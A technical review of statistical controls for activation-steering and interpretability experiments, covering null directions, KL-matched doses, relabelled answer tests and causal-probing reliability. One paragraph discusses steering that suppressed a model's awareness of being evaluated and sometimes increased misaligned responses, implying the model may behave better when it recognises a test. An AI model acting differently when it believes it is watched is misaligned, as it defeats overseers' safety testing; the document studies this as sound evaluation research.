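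Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and isotropic vectors don't reflect this. Daniel (2024) drew artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones in GPT-2 small, and used the difference between two of them as a null direction. These directions changed the model's output more than isotropic directions of equal length. Earlier work had found that replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the output far more than an isotropic step as long as the reconstruction error. Compared with the new null directions, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the result varied between layers.

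Daniel also found a flaw in an earlier null that used the same covariance. That null pushed the original activation x towards a random activation r, along r − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of r. Much of the measured effect came from removing part of x.

A third kind of null direction is a random mixture of the few directions along which activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Using such a mixture keeps the perturbation inside the subspace that the activations mainly occupy.

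The fourth kind reuses the steering vector's own examples. A mean difference built from n pairs of prompts is the average of the differences dᵢ between the two activations in each pair. To make a sign-shuffled direction, the researcher multiplies each dᵢ by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

v_shuffled = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

This swaps the labels in about half of the pairs, but keeps the prompts, the activations and the averaging.

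### Why equal length is not equal dose

Null directions are a fair comparison only when the perturbations are matched in strength. Perturbations of equal length can differ greatly in their effect, so it is fairer to match them on off-target KL (κ), which measures how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text.

A short derivation shows what this matching does. Adding cv to the activations changes the model's output distribution. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is zero at c = 0 and can never be negative, so c = 0 is a minimum and the first-order term vanishes. For small pushes, this leaves

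κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the output distribution changes along each direction. The behaviour score s does have a first-order term, so its shift is Δs ≈ c vᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the gradient of the score. Solving the first equation for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

The length of v no longer matters, because doubling v doubles both the numerator and the denominator. At a fixed κ, one direction outperforms another only if it changes the behaviour more for the same disturbance to unrelated text.

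The two ways of matching can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose two directions of length 1 have these properties:

| Direction | vᵀFv | vᵀ∇s | Δs at c = 10 | κ at c = 10 | Δs at κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.002 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Q | 0.00002 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 6 |

At the same κ, Q has twice the effect of P, because Q hardly disturbs unrelated text and can therefore be ten times as long. At equal length, P looks five times as effective as Q.

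The approximation fails for large perturbations, so a researcher who relies on it could badly misjudge the dose needed to leave an activation plateau. A safer method is to adjust c for each direction until the measured κ reaches the target, though the doses will still match only on the chosen sample of unrelated text.

### The SteerCheck audit

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used this matching to test a mean-difference steering vector that made Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They measured, in logits, how far the vector moved a forced choice between two answers on 128 test items. They drew 320 null directions from each of three families: isotropic, PCA subspace (the top eight components) and sign-shuffled. For each of the 960 null directions and for the steering vector, they searched for a strength that gave an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11, using only unrelated prompts. They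 fixed the criteria for passing before they saw the results.

The steering vector moved the choice by 4.23 logits on average.

| Null family | 95th percentile of the null effects | Draws that reached 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of the cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.34 |
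| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 |

The criterion was a corrected p-value below 0.01 against each family. The steering vector met it for the first two families but not for the third. A researcher who used only isotropic directions, as many do, would have reported a clear success.

The vector also had to pass a second test, based on the items it affected worst. Luo and colleagues compared the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile, with the same statistic for the null directions. The vector's value was −1.5, so at least seven items moved 1.5 logits or more the wrong way, and it failed the test against all three families of null directions. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often a good direction would pass this test, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as proof that the vector lacks it.

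### How many draws a test needs

If k of B null directions do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the steering vector were another draw from the null family, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 directions, so its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 320 draws, the p-values are 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Luo and colleagues corrected them for multiple testing with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest becomes 3/321, or 0.0093. The second would be 0.0062, so it is raised to 0.0093. The largest stays at 5/321, or 0.0156. If only two shuffled directions had reached the steering vector's effect, the largest p-value would have been 3/321 and the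 vector would have passed this part of the test.

Luo and colleagues first tried 100 draws per family. With three tests, the smallest possible corrected p-value is then 3/101, or 0.0297, so no direction could have passed at 0.01, however strong its effect. In general, m tests at level α need more than m/α − 1 draws each, so three tests at 0.01 need at least 300 draws each.

The correction is stricter than necessary here because it limits the chance of passing at least one of several tests by luck, and this vector had to pass all of them. Without the correction, the smallest possible p-value from 100 draws would be 1/101, or 0.0099, which is just low enough to pass. The comparison with shuffled directions would still have failed, with a p-value of 0.0156.

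The same problem can arise even with thousands of resamples. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 1,300 secondary tests with 10,000 resamples each to see whether a model's activations predicted the next events in a story better than the text did. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but for any test to pass, the lowest p-value had to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. They recognised that no test could have passed, so they drew no conclusion from the lack of significant results.

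### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

Shuffling the signs doesn't fully remove the original direction. In the extreme case where all the pairs have the same difference d, the shuffled average is d multiplied by the average of the random signs. This vector is usually short, but matching the dose scales it back up to d or −d. About half of the null directions would then be identical to the steering vector, so the p-value would be about 0.5 and a perfectly consistent direction would fail the test.

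In a less extreme case, every pair's difference has a component of length 3 along the mean difference and an unrelated component of length 4 perpendicular to it, which gives a total length of 5. Averaging n of these with random signs leaves a component of typical size 3/√n along the mean difference and a total length of about 5/√n. The √n cancels, so the cosine with the original direction typically has a size of about 3/5, and more pairs would not reduce it. The general formula is

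A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the mean difference scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine. The more consistently the example pairs point the same way, the closer the shuffled directions are to the direction they are meant to test.

In the audit, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close copies of it. Luo and colleagues calculated standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92 for 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, with all the models from two related Qwen series. An average null effect near zero, such as Raj found with label-shuffled directions, can't rule out this problem, because the effects of close copies and their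 opposites cancel.

The overlap does not invalidate the p-value. The test assumes that if the labels carried no information, each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way. If that holds, chance alone would produce a result this good about 1.6 per cent of the time. But failing the test does not show that the vector is no better than unrelated directions, because many of the shuffled directions were closely related to it. Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict and recommend publishing A and the cosines, which take only a little linear algebra to compute, alongside the p-value.

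They also found that directions only loosely related to the steering vector worked well. Null directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85 per cent. So a vector can easily beat all the isotropic directions without being the best direction, or even close to it.

KL matching may help to explain this. Suppose the part of a null direction perpendicular to the steering vector has no effect on the behaviour, and its vᵀFv is a tenth of the steering vector's. At a cosine of 0.3, the formula for Δs then gives 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1), or 71 per cent of the full effect. The perpendicular part adds little to the KL divergence, so matching it takes a larger dose, which also scales up the part along the steering vector. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

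Shuffling these pairs could not have shown that the vector was specific to sycophancy, because in every pair the non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Reversing a pair's sign reverses both the difference in sycophancy and the difference in first word, so a vector that only favoured "No" would do as well against the shuffled directions as one that opposed sycophancy.

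### Checking that a good direction can pass

Failing a test means little if no perturbation could have passed it, so Luo and colleagues ran the full set of tests on continuing an English text in French, a behaviour they expected steering to change easily. They used 512 test items and 999 draws per family. The language vector passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text, chosen as a weaker comparison, failed in Qwen but passed in DeepSeek.

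These runs shuffled the signs differently, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. If all pairs had the same difference, balanced signs would cancel it completely. Balanced signs should therefore leave less of the original direction than independent signs would, so the language vector's success does not show that a good vector could have passed the original version of the test.

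The three passes were also fragile. A sensitivity analysis tests how wrong the assumption of equally likely signs could be before the conclusion changes. The usual measure, Γ, limits how uneven the odds may be. At Γ = 1.10, the chance that a pair points one way can be anywhere from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent. In the worst case within that range, none of the three still passed, so the passes depend on the signs being almost perfectly balanced.

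For the original audit, Luo and colleagues also built artificial directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. They counted a direction as detected if its effect exceeded the 95th percentile of all three null families, with 100 draws per family. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 were detected, but those with a cosine of 0.15 were not, even though the latter had an average effect of 3.9 logits. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, so even under this more lenient rule, the comparison could miss a direction about as strong as the steering vector.

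### New questions and a failed judge

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with new data, building vectors from one set of factual claims and testing them on 1,024 others. In Qwen, the margin moved in the intended direction, but the number of correct choices did not clearly increase. In DeepSeek, neither measure improved reliably, and in Gemma-3-27B the margin moved the wrong way. None of the three vectors passed all the tests.

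They also tested the original Qwen vector and a DeepSeek vector on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right. That pattern suggests a general tendency to contradict the user, which comparisons with null directions on wrong-user prompts alone would not have revealed.

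Three people rated the freely written answers. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and not statistically clear. Luo and colleagues had planned to use another language model to judge the much larger number of answers produced with null directions, provided it reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 against the human ratings. Macro-F1 scores each category on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages those scores. The judge reached only 0.56 and scored zero on one of the main categories.

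By the judge's labels, 77 per cent of the steered Qwen answers met all the quality criteria, compared with 81 per cent for the median null direction. This suggests that steering did not improve written answers more than null directions did, but the judge disagrees with people too often for its 246,528 labels to be reliable evidence either way.

### Random directions are not neutral

The isotropic random directions in the audit raised the score by 1.12 logits on average, though researchers often expect a random direction to leave the behaviour unchanged. This average can't be a linear effect, because an isotropic draw is as likely to be v as −v and linear effects would cancel. It must come from effects that don't depend on the direction's sign, such as a general weakening of the model's preferences.

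Almost all of the steering vector's 4.23-logit effect depends on which way the vector points, so a generic effect of this kind does not account for a quarter of it. When Luo and colleagues reversed the vector, the score changed by −3.90. Half the difference between the two results, 4.07, is the part that reverses with the direction, and half their sum, 0.17, is the part that doesn't. Reversing a vector takes one extra run and gives information that hundreds of random draws do not.

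Jung and colleagues found that steering with a random vector had the opposite effect to steering with a probe's direction. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a probe for whether the next event would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. Their control was one random vector perpendicular to the probe's direction. This vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength and by 7.8 at the highest.

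| Push at the second-highest strength | Change from no steering | Change from the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
| Away from social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |

Steering along the probe's direction moved the share both up and down relative to either baseline, but which push looks stronger depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the unsteered model, the random vector's effect is a result to explain, whereas using the random vector as the baseline means the reported effects include any quirks of that one vector. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control. They tested 100 stories per condition, which is enough to show reliably that the two directions differ, but more stories could not show how unusual the probe's direction is among directions in general. With only one random direction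 for comparison, the smallest possible p-value for that question is 1/2.

The issue matters for pre-release safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that inhibit internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering made the model say less often that it was in a test, and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, or any perturbation of that strength may make bad behaviour more likely. To separate these explanations, researchers need to test many random vectors at matched strength and measure both the average and the spread of their effects.

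The news site gentic.news concludes that a replication on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights, undermines the use of random or unrelated vectors as neutral controls. This second-hand account is much weaker evidence than Jung and colleagues' measurements, but it raises the same concern.

### A rival concept as the control

None of the four null families tests whether a vector's effect is specific to the concept it is named after. A vector for "honest" might beat every random direction because it makes answers more formal, and a vector for "polite" might do the same. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests for specificity by building two vectors with the same recipe and data, using instructions that differ only in the ethical framework they name. The rival framework's vector is the control, and specificity is how much better the target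 framework's vector does on the target's score. The two vectors turned out to be interchangeable.

The study also required a vector to be useful. This included raising the target's score at least 1/12 above that of the unsteered response and at least 1/24 above the score with matched random vectors. A vector can pass both comparisons and still have no specificity.

Two rival vectors can be compared without scoring their responses, by counting the prompts on which the responses are identical. If the model always picks its most probable token, each vector produces a single response to each prompt. When both vectors produce the same response, any scoring rule based only on the situation and the response gives them the same score. If this happens for 80 per cent of prompts, their average scores can differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

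### Dead salmon and randomised networks

Another control applies the same method to a randomised network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes running the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculating a p-value with the formula used for null directions.

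The paper tests this on probes of BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat chance at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

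A third experiment shows that probes' success can come partly from the initial token vectors. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m, a small language model, and those on the initial token vectors explained about 45 per cent of the variance. After the researchers randomised all the later layers, probes on the last layer still explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the randomised layers, so training had added something, but comparing them with chance would have greatly exaggerated how much.

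Much of the information is already present in the word vectors and survives random processing, so a good probe score on the other layers is weak evidence that they compute anything relevant. The paper doesn't conclude that these layers lack the information.

The paper also responds to the objection that researchers should improve the methods instead of adding statistics. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also argues that judging explanations only by their practical usefulness doesn't remove the need for a null, because a benchmark without one can still reward an artefact. It accepts that exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses before testing them, does not need the full procedure. Randomised networks don't solve what the paper considers the deepest problem, that several incompatible explanations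 may fit the same trained network.

For some measurements, a randomised network is the wrong comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied how gradients line up with particular directions, and used random directions in the trained network as its null. It rejected random weights because gradients in an untrained network are orders of magnitude larger. Randomised networks are also a poor comparison for steering, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish and has no refusals or sycophancy to change. They are more useful for checking the method used to find a direction. If the same method also finds a convincing "refusal direction" in a network that can't refuse, finding one in the trained network is little evidence of a refusal mechanism, and the evidence has to come from how the direction affects the trained model's behaviour.

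## Finding out what the perturbation changed

Comparisons with null directions could not show whether SteerCheck's steering vector reduced sycophancy or only made the word "No" more likely. To settle a question like this, researchers can alter the test so that each explanation predicts a different result.

### Following the meaning or the letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* does this with questions about social norms. In NormBank, its main dataset, each item describes a behaviour and a context that makes it taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The researchers presented each item with the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and recorded the activation just before the answer. They averaged the difference in activation between matched expected and taboo items to get a direction from "taboo"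 to "expected", and did the same for the other two pairs of labels.

These directions mix two kinds of information. When the model is about to answer C, its activation may reflect both the judgement that the behaviour is expected and the letter it will output. As long as "expected" is option C, steering with either kind of information makes C more likely.

The researchers therefore kept each direction, its layer and its strength fixed, and changed which letter stood for which label. Suppose the options become "A. expected", "B. taboo" and "C. normal". A direction that encodes the judgement should now raise A relative to B, while one that encodes the letter should still raise C relative to A. The table shows how much steering changed each margin, averaged over four models and the three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length.

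| Labels for A, B and C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |

With the original labels, the two explanations predict the same result, so the effect of 4.63 does not distinguish between them. Under every relabelling, steering affected the old letters more than the meaning. The effect on meaning was largest in the last row, where "taboo" is still option A, so pushing A down increases this effect under either explanation.

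However, the directions did not follow the letters alone. The direction from "taboo" to "normal", for example, originally moved B relative to A. Its effect on meaning is the change in C minus the change in B in the second row of the table, and the change in A minus the change in C in the third row. If steering changed each letter's score by the same amount whatever the labels, these two effects and the letter effect (the change in B minus the change in A) would add up to zero. The same holds for the other directions, so the two meaning effects would add up to about −3.0. They actually add up to −1.3, which suggests that part of the steering effect depended on the meaning.

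Option C was also always on the third line, so the directions might have followed the line instead of the letter. To check, the researchers varied the order of the lines and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, which made 108 versions of each question. In all four models, the effect followed the symbol's place in its series (C, Z or 3) more than the line. The effect was much weaker with unfamiliar symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Averaged over all the versions, the effect followed the symbol more than the meaning in three models, but followed the meaning more in Qwen.

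The unsteered models answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with a third by chance, so errors in applying the new labels might explain the pattern. But it was similar for pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six labellings, where the average effect on the symbols was still 0.43 larger than on the meaning.

### The part of the direction that moved the letters

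To locate the letter effect, the researchers used gradients to find how a small change in the activation raises one letter's logit relative to another's. In each model, 4 to 16 directions accounted for at least 90 per cent of the gradients' squared length. The researchers then split each steering direction into a part within the space that these letter-sensitive directions span and a part perpendicular to it.

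The letter-sensitive part had 15.4 per cent of the steering direction's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of its effect on the old letters. The perpendicular part, with the other 84.6 per cent of the squared length, kept 1.0 per cent of the effect. The effect percentages come from a separate measurement in option probabilities, where the full effect was 0.215, so they do not apply directly to the 4.63.

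After the researchers removed the letter-sensitive part of the steering direction, the remainder changed the meaning margin by only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole direction, so it was not a clean direction for the judgement. They also built a direction of the same length from the letter gradients alone. Its effect on the old letters was 0.417, almost twice that of the steering direction. A direction can therefore score highly on this test without containing any information about social norms.

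### Where the pattern reverses

In MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the directions again followed the letters on average, although Qwen was again an exception. In Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, OK or good, the directions followed the meaning instead. Their average effect on the meaning was positive under all five relabellings and always larger than their effect on the letters.

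The dataset may not be the reason for the reversal. The researchers steered three of the four models about halfway through their layers for Social Chemistry 101 and three-quarters of the way through for NormBank. When they tested NormBank at half depth, the effect on meaning was also larger than the effect on letters. The experiments on the two datasets also differed in steering strength and example pairing, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

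The study also averaged the directions from all six labellings to build a better direction, which should cancel much of the letter information. With this balanced direction, the effect on meaning exceeded the effect on symbols by 0.96 on average, whereas the original direction had favoured the symbols by 0.58. Only Mistral still followed the symbols slightly more. Under the original labelling, the original direction scored 4.62 and the balanced direction 1.26, so a researcher who used only that labelling would have picked the wrong direction. The balanced direction did better when the models had to complete the label word itself, scoring 3.91 compared with 2.85.

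Neither direction made the models better at telling contexts apart. Compared with random directions, steering with them did not make the models correctly rank the chef above the engineer more often in any of four answer formats. Adding the same vector to every input can make "expected" a more likely answer for all of them without helping the model distinguish expected from taboo behaviour.

### A repair that only pushed one label

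Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe an apparent repair of a reasoning failure. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. It answered "entailment" almost every time, including on every question whose correct answer was "contradiction". They built a steering vector from the difference between successful and failed cases. When they steered the model only on the "contradiction" questions, its accuracy on them rose to 100 per cent.

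But anyone who can select those questions already knows the answers. When Yuan and Vlachos steered the model on questions it already handled well, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because it often answered "contradiction" where the statement did follow. On three other reasoning benchmarks, steering had the same effect as adding a constant to the label's logit. The vector had pushed the model towards a label without repairing its reasoning.

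A check on unrelated tasks would have missed this, because trivia questions don't use the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos therefore propose a test with four steps:

1. Find related rules that use the same labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95 per cent accurate.
2. Steer every question about those rules, without selecting any.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count the errors that use the target label.
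4. Treat the intervention as a push towards a label if accuracy falls significantly and most errors use that label, or as a genuine repair if accuracy stays at 95 per cent or above.

To count as a repair, steering must do more than preserve accuracy, because a vector with no effect would also do that. The same steering, applied to every question, must also improve accuracy on the rules the model previously got wrong.

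### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can also measure side effects inside the network. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested edits to grammatical number. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks", to agree with the singular "boy" rather than the plural "keys". An edit might aim to make the activation represent the subject as plural while still representing "keys" as plural.

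Canby and colleagues call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with validation probes, which predict each property from the edited activation. These probes are not used to design the edit and are trained on separate text, because testing an edit with the probe it was designed to change would be circular. They also balanced the validation probes' training data so that the subject's grammatical number did not predict the other noun's. Otherwise, a probe for one noun could have relied on information about the other.

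The scores use the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an edit that replaces one value of a property with another, they are

completeness C = 1 − TV(P_after, P_goal)

selectivity S = 1 − TV(Q_after, Q_before) / m

reliability R = 2CS / (C + S)

P is the validation probe's output for the target property, and Q is its output for a property that should stay fixed. P_goal gives the new value a probability of 1, and m is the largest distance that Q could have moved. If the edit is meant to remove the target property instead, P_goal gives every value equal probability, and the distance is rescaled so that completeness still ranges from 0 to 1.

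Suppose the probes initially assign a probability of 0.02 to the subject being plural and 0.90 to the nearby noun being plural. A strong edit raises the first probability to 0.98 but lowers the second to 0.18. The edit's completeness is 0.98. The nearby noun's probabilities have moved by 0.72 out of a possible 0.90, so the edit's selectivity is 1 − 0.72/0.90 = 0.20.

| Edit | Plural subject | Plural nearby noun | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
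|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit can't score well by changing everything or nothing. An ordinary average would give the strong edit 0.59 and no edit 0.51.

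### Which editing methods did best

Every method Canby and colleagues tested had a trade-off between completeness and selectivity as its strength increased. An earlier version of the paper gives scores for the last layer of BERT, with each method at its most reliable strength. The table shows four of the six methods.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
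| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that predicts the property linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the large gap in completeness between them comes from replacing the value instead of removing it. Part of this gap may come from the measurement. Replacement can change "boy" to "boys", but removal would leave a noun that is neither singular nor plural. English has no such nouns, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal produces. INLP's low completeness may therefore reflect the probes as much as the edit.

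In BERT, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. In the version published in 2025, which covers BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method had perfect completeness and was mostly more reliable than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods, but this comparison comes from the new method's own developers.

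More complete and reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. But the nonlinear methods had their largest effects when applied more strongly than was most reliable, and at those strengths they also damaged the other noun's number more. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an edit left other properties intact.

The reliability score also depends on what the validation probes can read. In the network with a copied unit, a probe that read the ignored copy could indicate that an edit to that copy was complete, although the output would never change. Selectivity covers only the properties a researcher thinks to measure, which in this experiment meant the grammatical number of one other noun.

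### Choosing an outcome measure

Even a clean edit can lead to the wrong conclusion if the researcher measures the wrong output. Each common measure supports a different claim.

| Outcome measure | Claim it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | The perturbation shifts the model's preference between given answers | Whether the answer changes |
| Choice made | The perturbation changes which option the model picks | Whether the model does the same without options |
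| Generated text, checked by a rule | The perturbation changes a feature the rule detects, such as language or format | Whether the text is correct or useful |
| Graded text | The perturbation changes the behaviour that the grading instructions describe | Mistakes and biases of the grader |

To show that a perturbation changed a model's choices, researchers have to count the choices themselves. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between two tasks and steered them by adding a preference vector at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. The researchers ran every pair in both orders so that a general preference for the first task would not be mistaken for an effect of steering. The vector changed which task the model chose, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. This is evidence that the vector affects choices between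 two tasks in a prompt, but it doesn't show an effect on everything the model prefers.

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published steering directions for two Llama-2 chat models in both formats. The multiple-choice column shows the change in the margin, and the open-ended column shows the change in a grade from 0 to 10. A positive value in either column means more of the named behaviour.

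| Behaviour and model size | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The columns use different scales and doses, so the sizes of their changes are not comparable. But the multiple-choice test showed large gains in refusal that did not appear in the models' open-ended answers. Of the six open-ended changes, only the increases in hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model were statistically clear, and the multiple-choice test did not show the increase in sycophancy.

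When the researchers swapped options A and B, the effects on hallucination and refusal were 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before, so these directions followed the content of the answers rather than their letters. The refusal direction made the models favour a prewritten refusal over a prewritten alternative, but did not make them refuse more often when they wrote their own answers.

### Checks to ask for

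Relabelling the answers is an easy check for any multiple-choice result. The researcher should freeze the direction and its strength before changing the labels, and confirm that the unsteered model understands the new key. In the NormBank study, the researchers asked questions such as "Which identifier means taboo?" and kept only the 62 of 72 combinations of model, labelling and symbols that passed. The Llama-2 models failed a similar test with made-up codewords, so their codeword results were not used as evidence about behaviour.

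A second test format should share as little as possible with the one used to build the direction. Replacing the answer letters with spelled-out labels still gives the model a fixed set of answers. Testing a claim about what a model writes requires free-text responses, as the refusal results show.

Before running the experiment, researchers should also name the properties that ought to stay fixed. These should include performance on tasks that use the same answer labels as the target task, since unrelated tasks may never reveal a push towards one label. Researchers still need to measure lost capability, because a perturbation can make the model worse at mathematics without pushing it towards any label.

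Automatic graders need checking against people who don't know which answers came from a steered model. SteerCheck's automatic judge failed such a check. The Llama-2 study used the median score of three language models and compared it with human scores on 180 responses. Two people scored each response, and one of the researchers settled the 17 largest disagreements. None of them knew the model or the dose. The automatic and human scores correlated at 0.93.

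Automatic and human scores can correlate well overall but less well on a particular behaviour. For refusal, their rank correlation was only 0.65. The more relevant test is whether people and automatic graders agree on the effect of steering. They agreed on its direction in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, behaviour and dose, and the correlation between the sizes of the effects was 0.89.

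## When a successful perturbation misleads about how the network works

Suppose a perturbation has passed every check so far: it changes the intended behaviour more than null directions do, its effect survives relabelled answers, and other abilities stay intact. This is good evidence that the intervention works. It doesn't establish that the network normally produces the behaviour in the same way, although researchers often draw that conclusion. That claim needs separate evidence, because a perturbation can cause the behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

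A claim about how the network works can be false even when the perturbation changes behaviour exactly as predicted. The perturbation may create an activation that the network never produces by itself, or it may work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Other directions or algorithms may explain the result equally well.

### Activations outside the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a perturbed activation divergent if it lies outside the range the network produces on natural inputs. Even swapping coordinates between two natural activations can produce a divergent one. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41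 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They measure divergence with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. If the natural values are −1 and 1 and both perturbed values are 0, both sets average 0, but each value would have to move by 1, so the distance is 1. As a baseline, they compare natural activations with other natural activations.

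Grant and colleagues applied this measure to three common methods: shifting activations by a mean difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is an interchange intervention on a learned direction or larger subspace of the activations, trained so that swapping it between two runs gives the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. All three methods produced more divergence than the baseline. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

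Some divergence is harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h doesn't change W's output. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. A swap might set that coordinate to 2 when the other values never naturally occur with a 2 there, but the output will be the same as for any other positive value. Whether divergence matters therefore depends on the claim. Adding v can't affect a claim about W's output, but it could mislead someone who studies the individual products that are summed to compute that output.

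Grant and colleagues give a small example of harmful divergence. An activation with four coordinates feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

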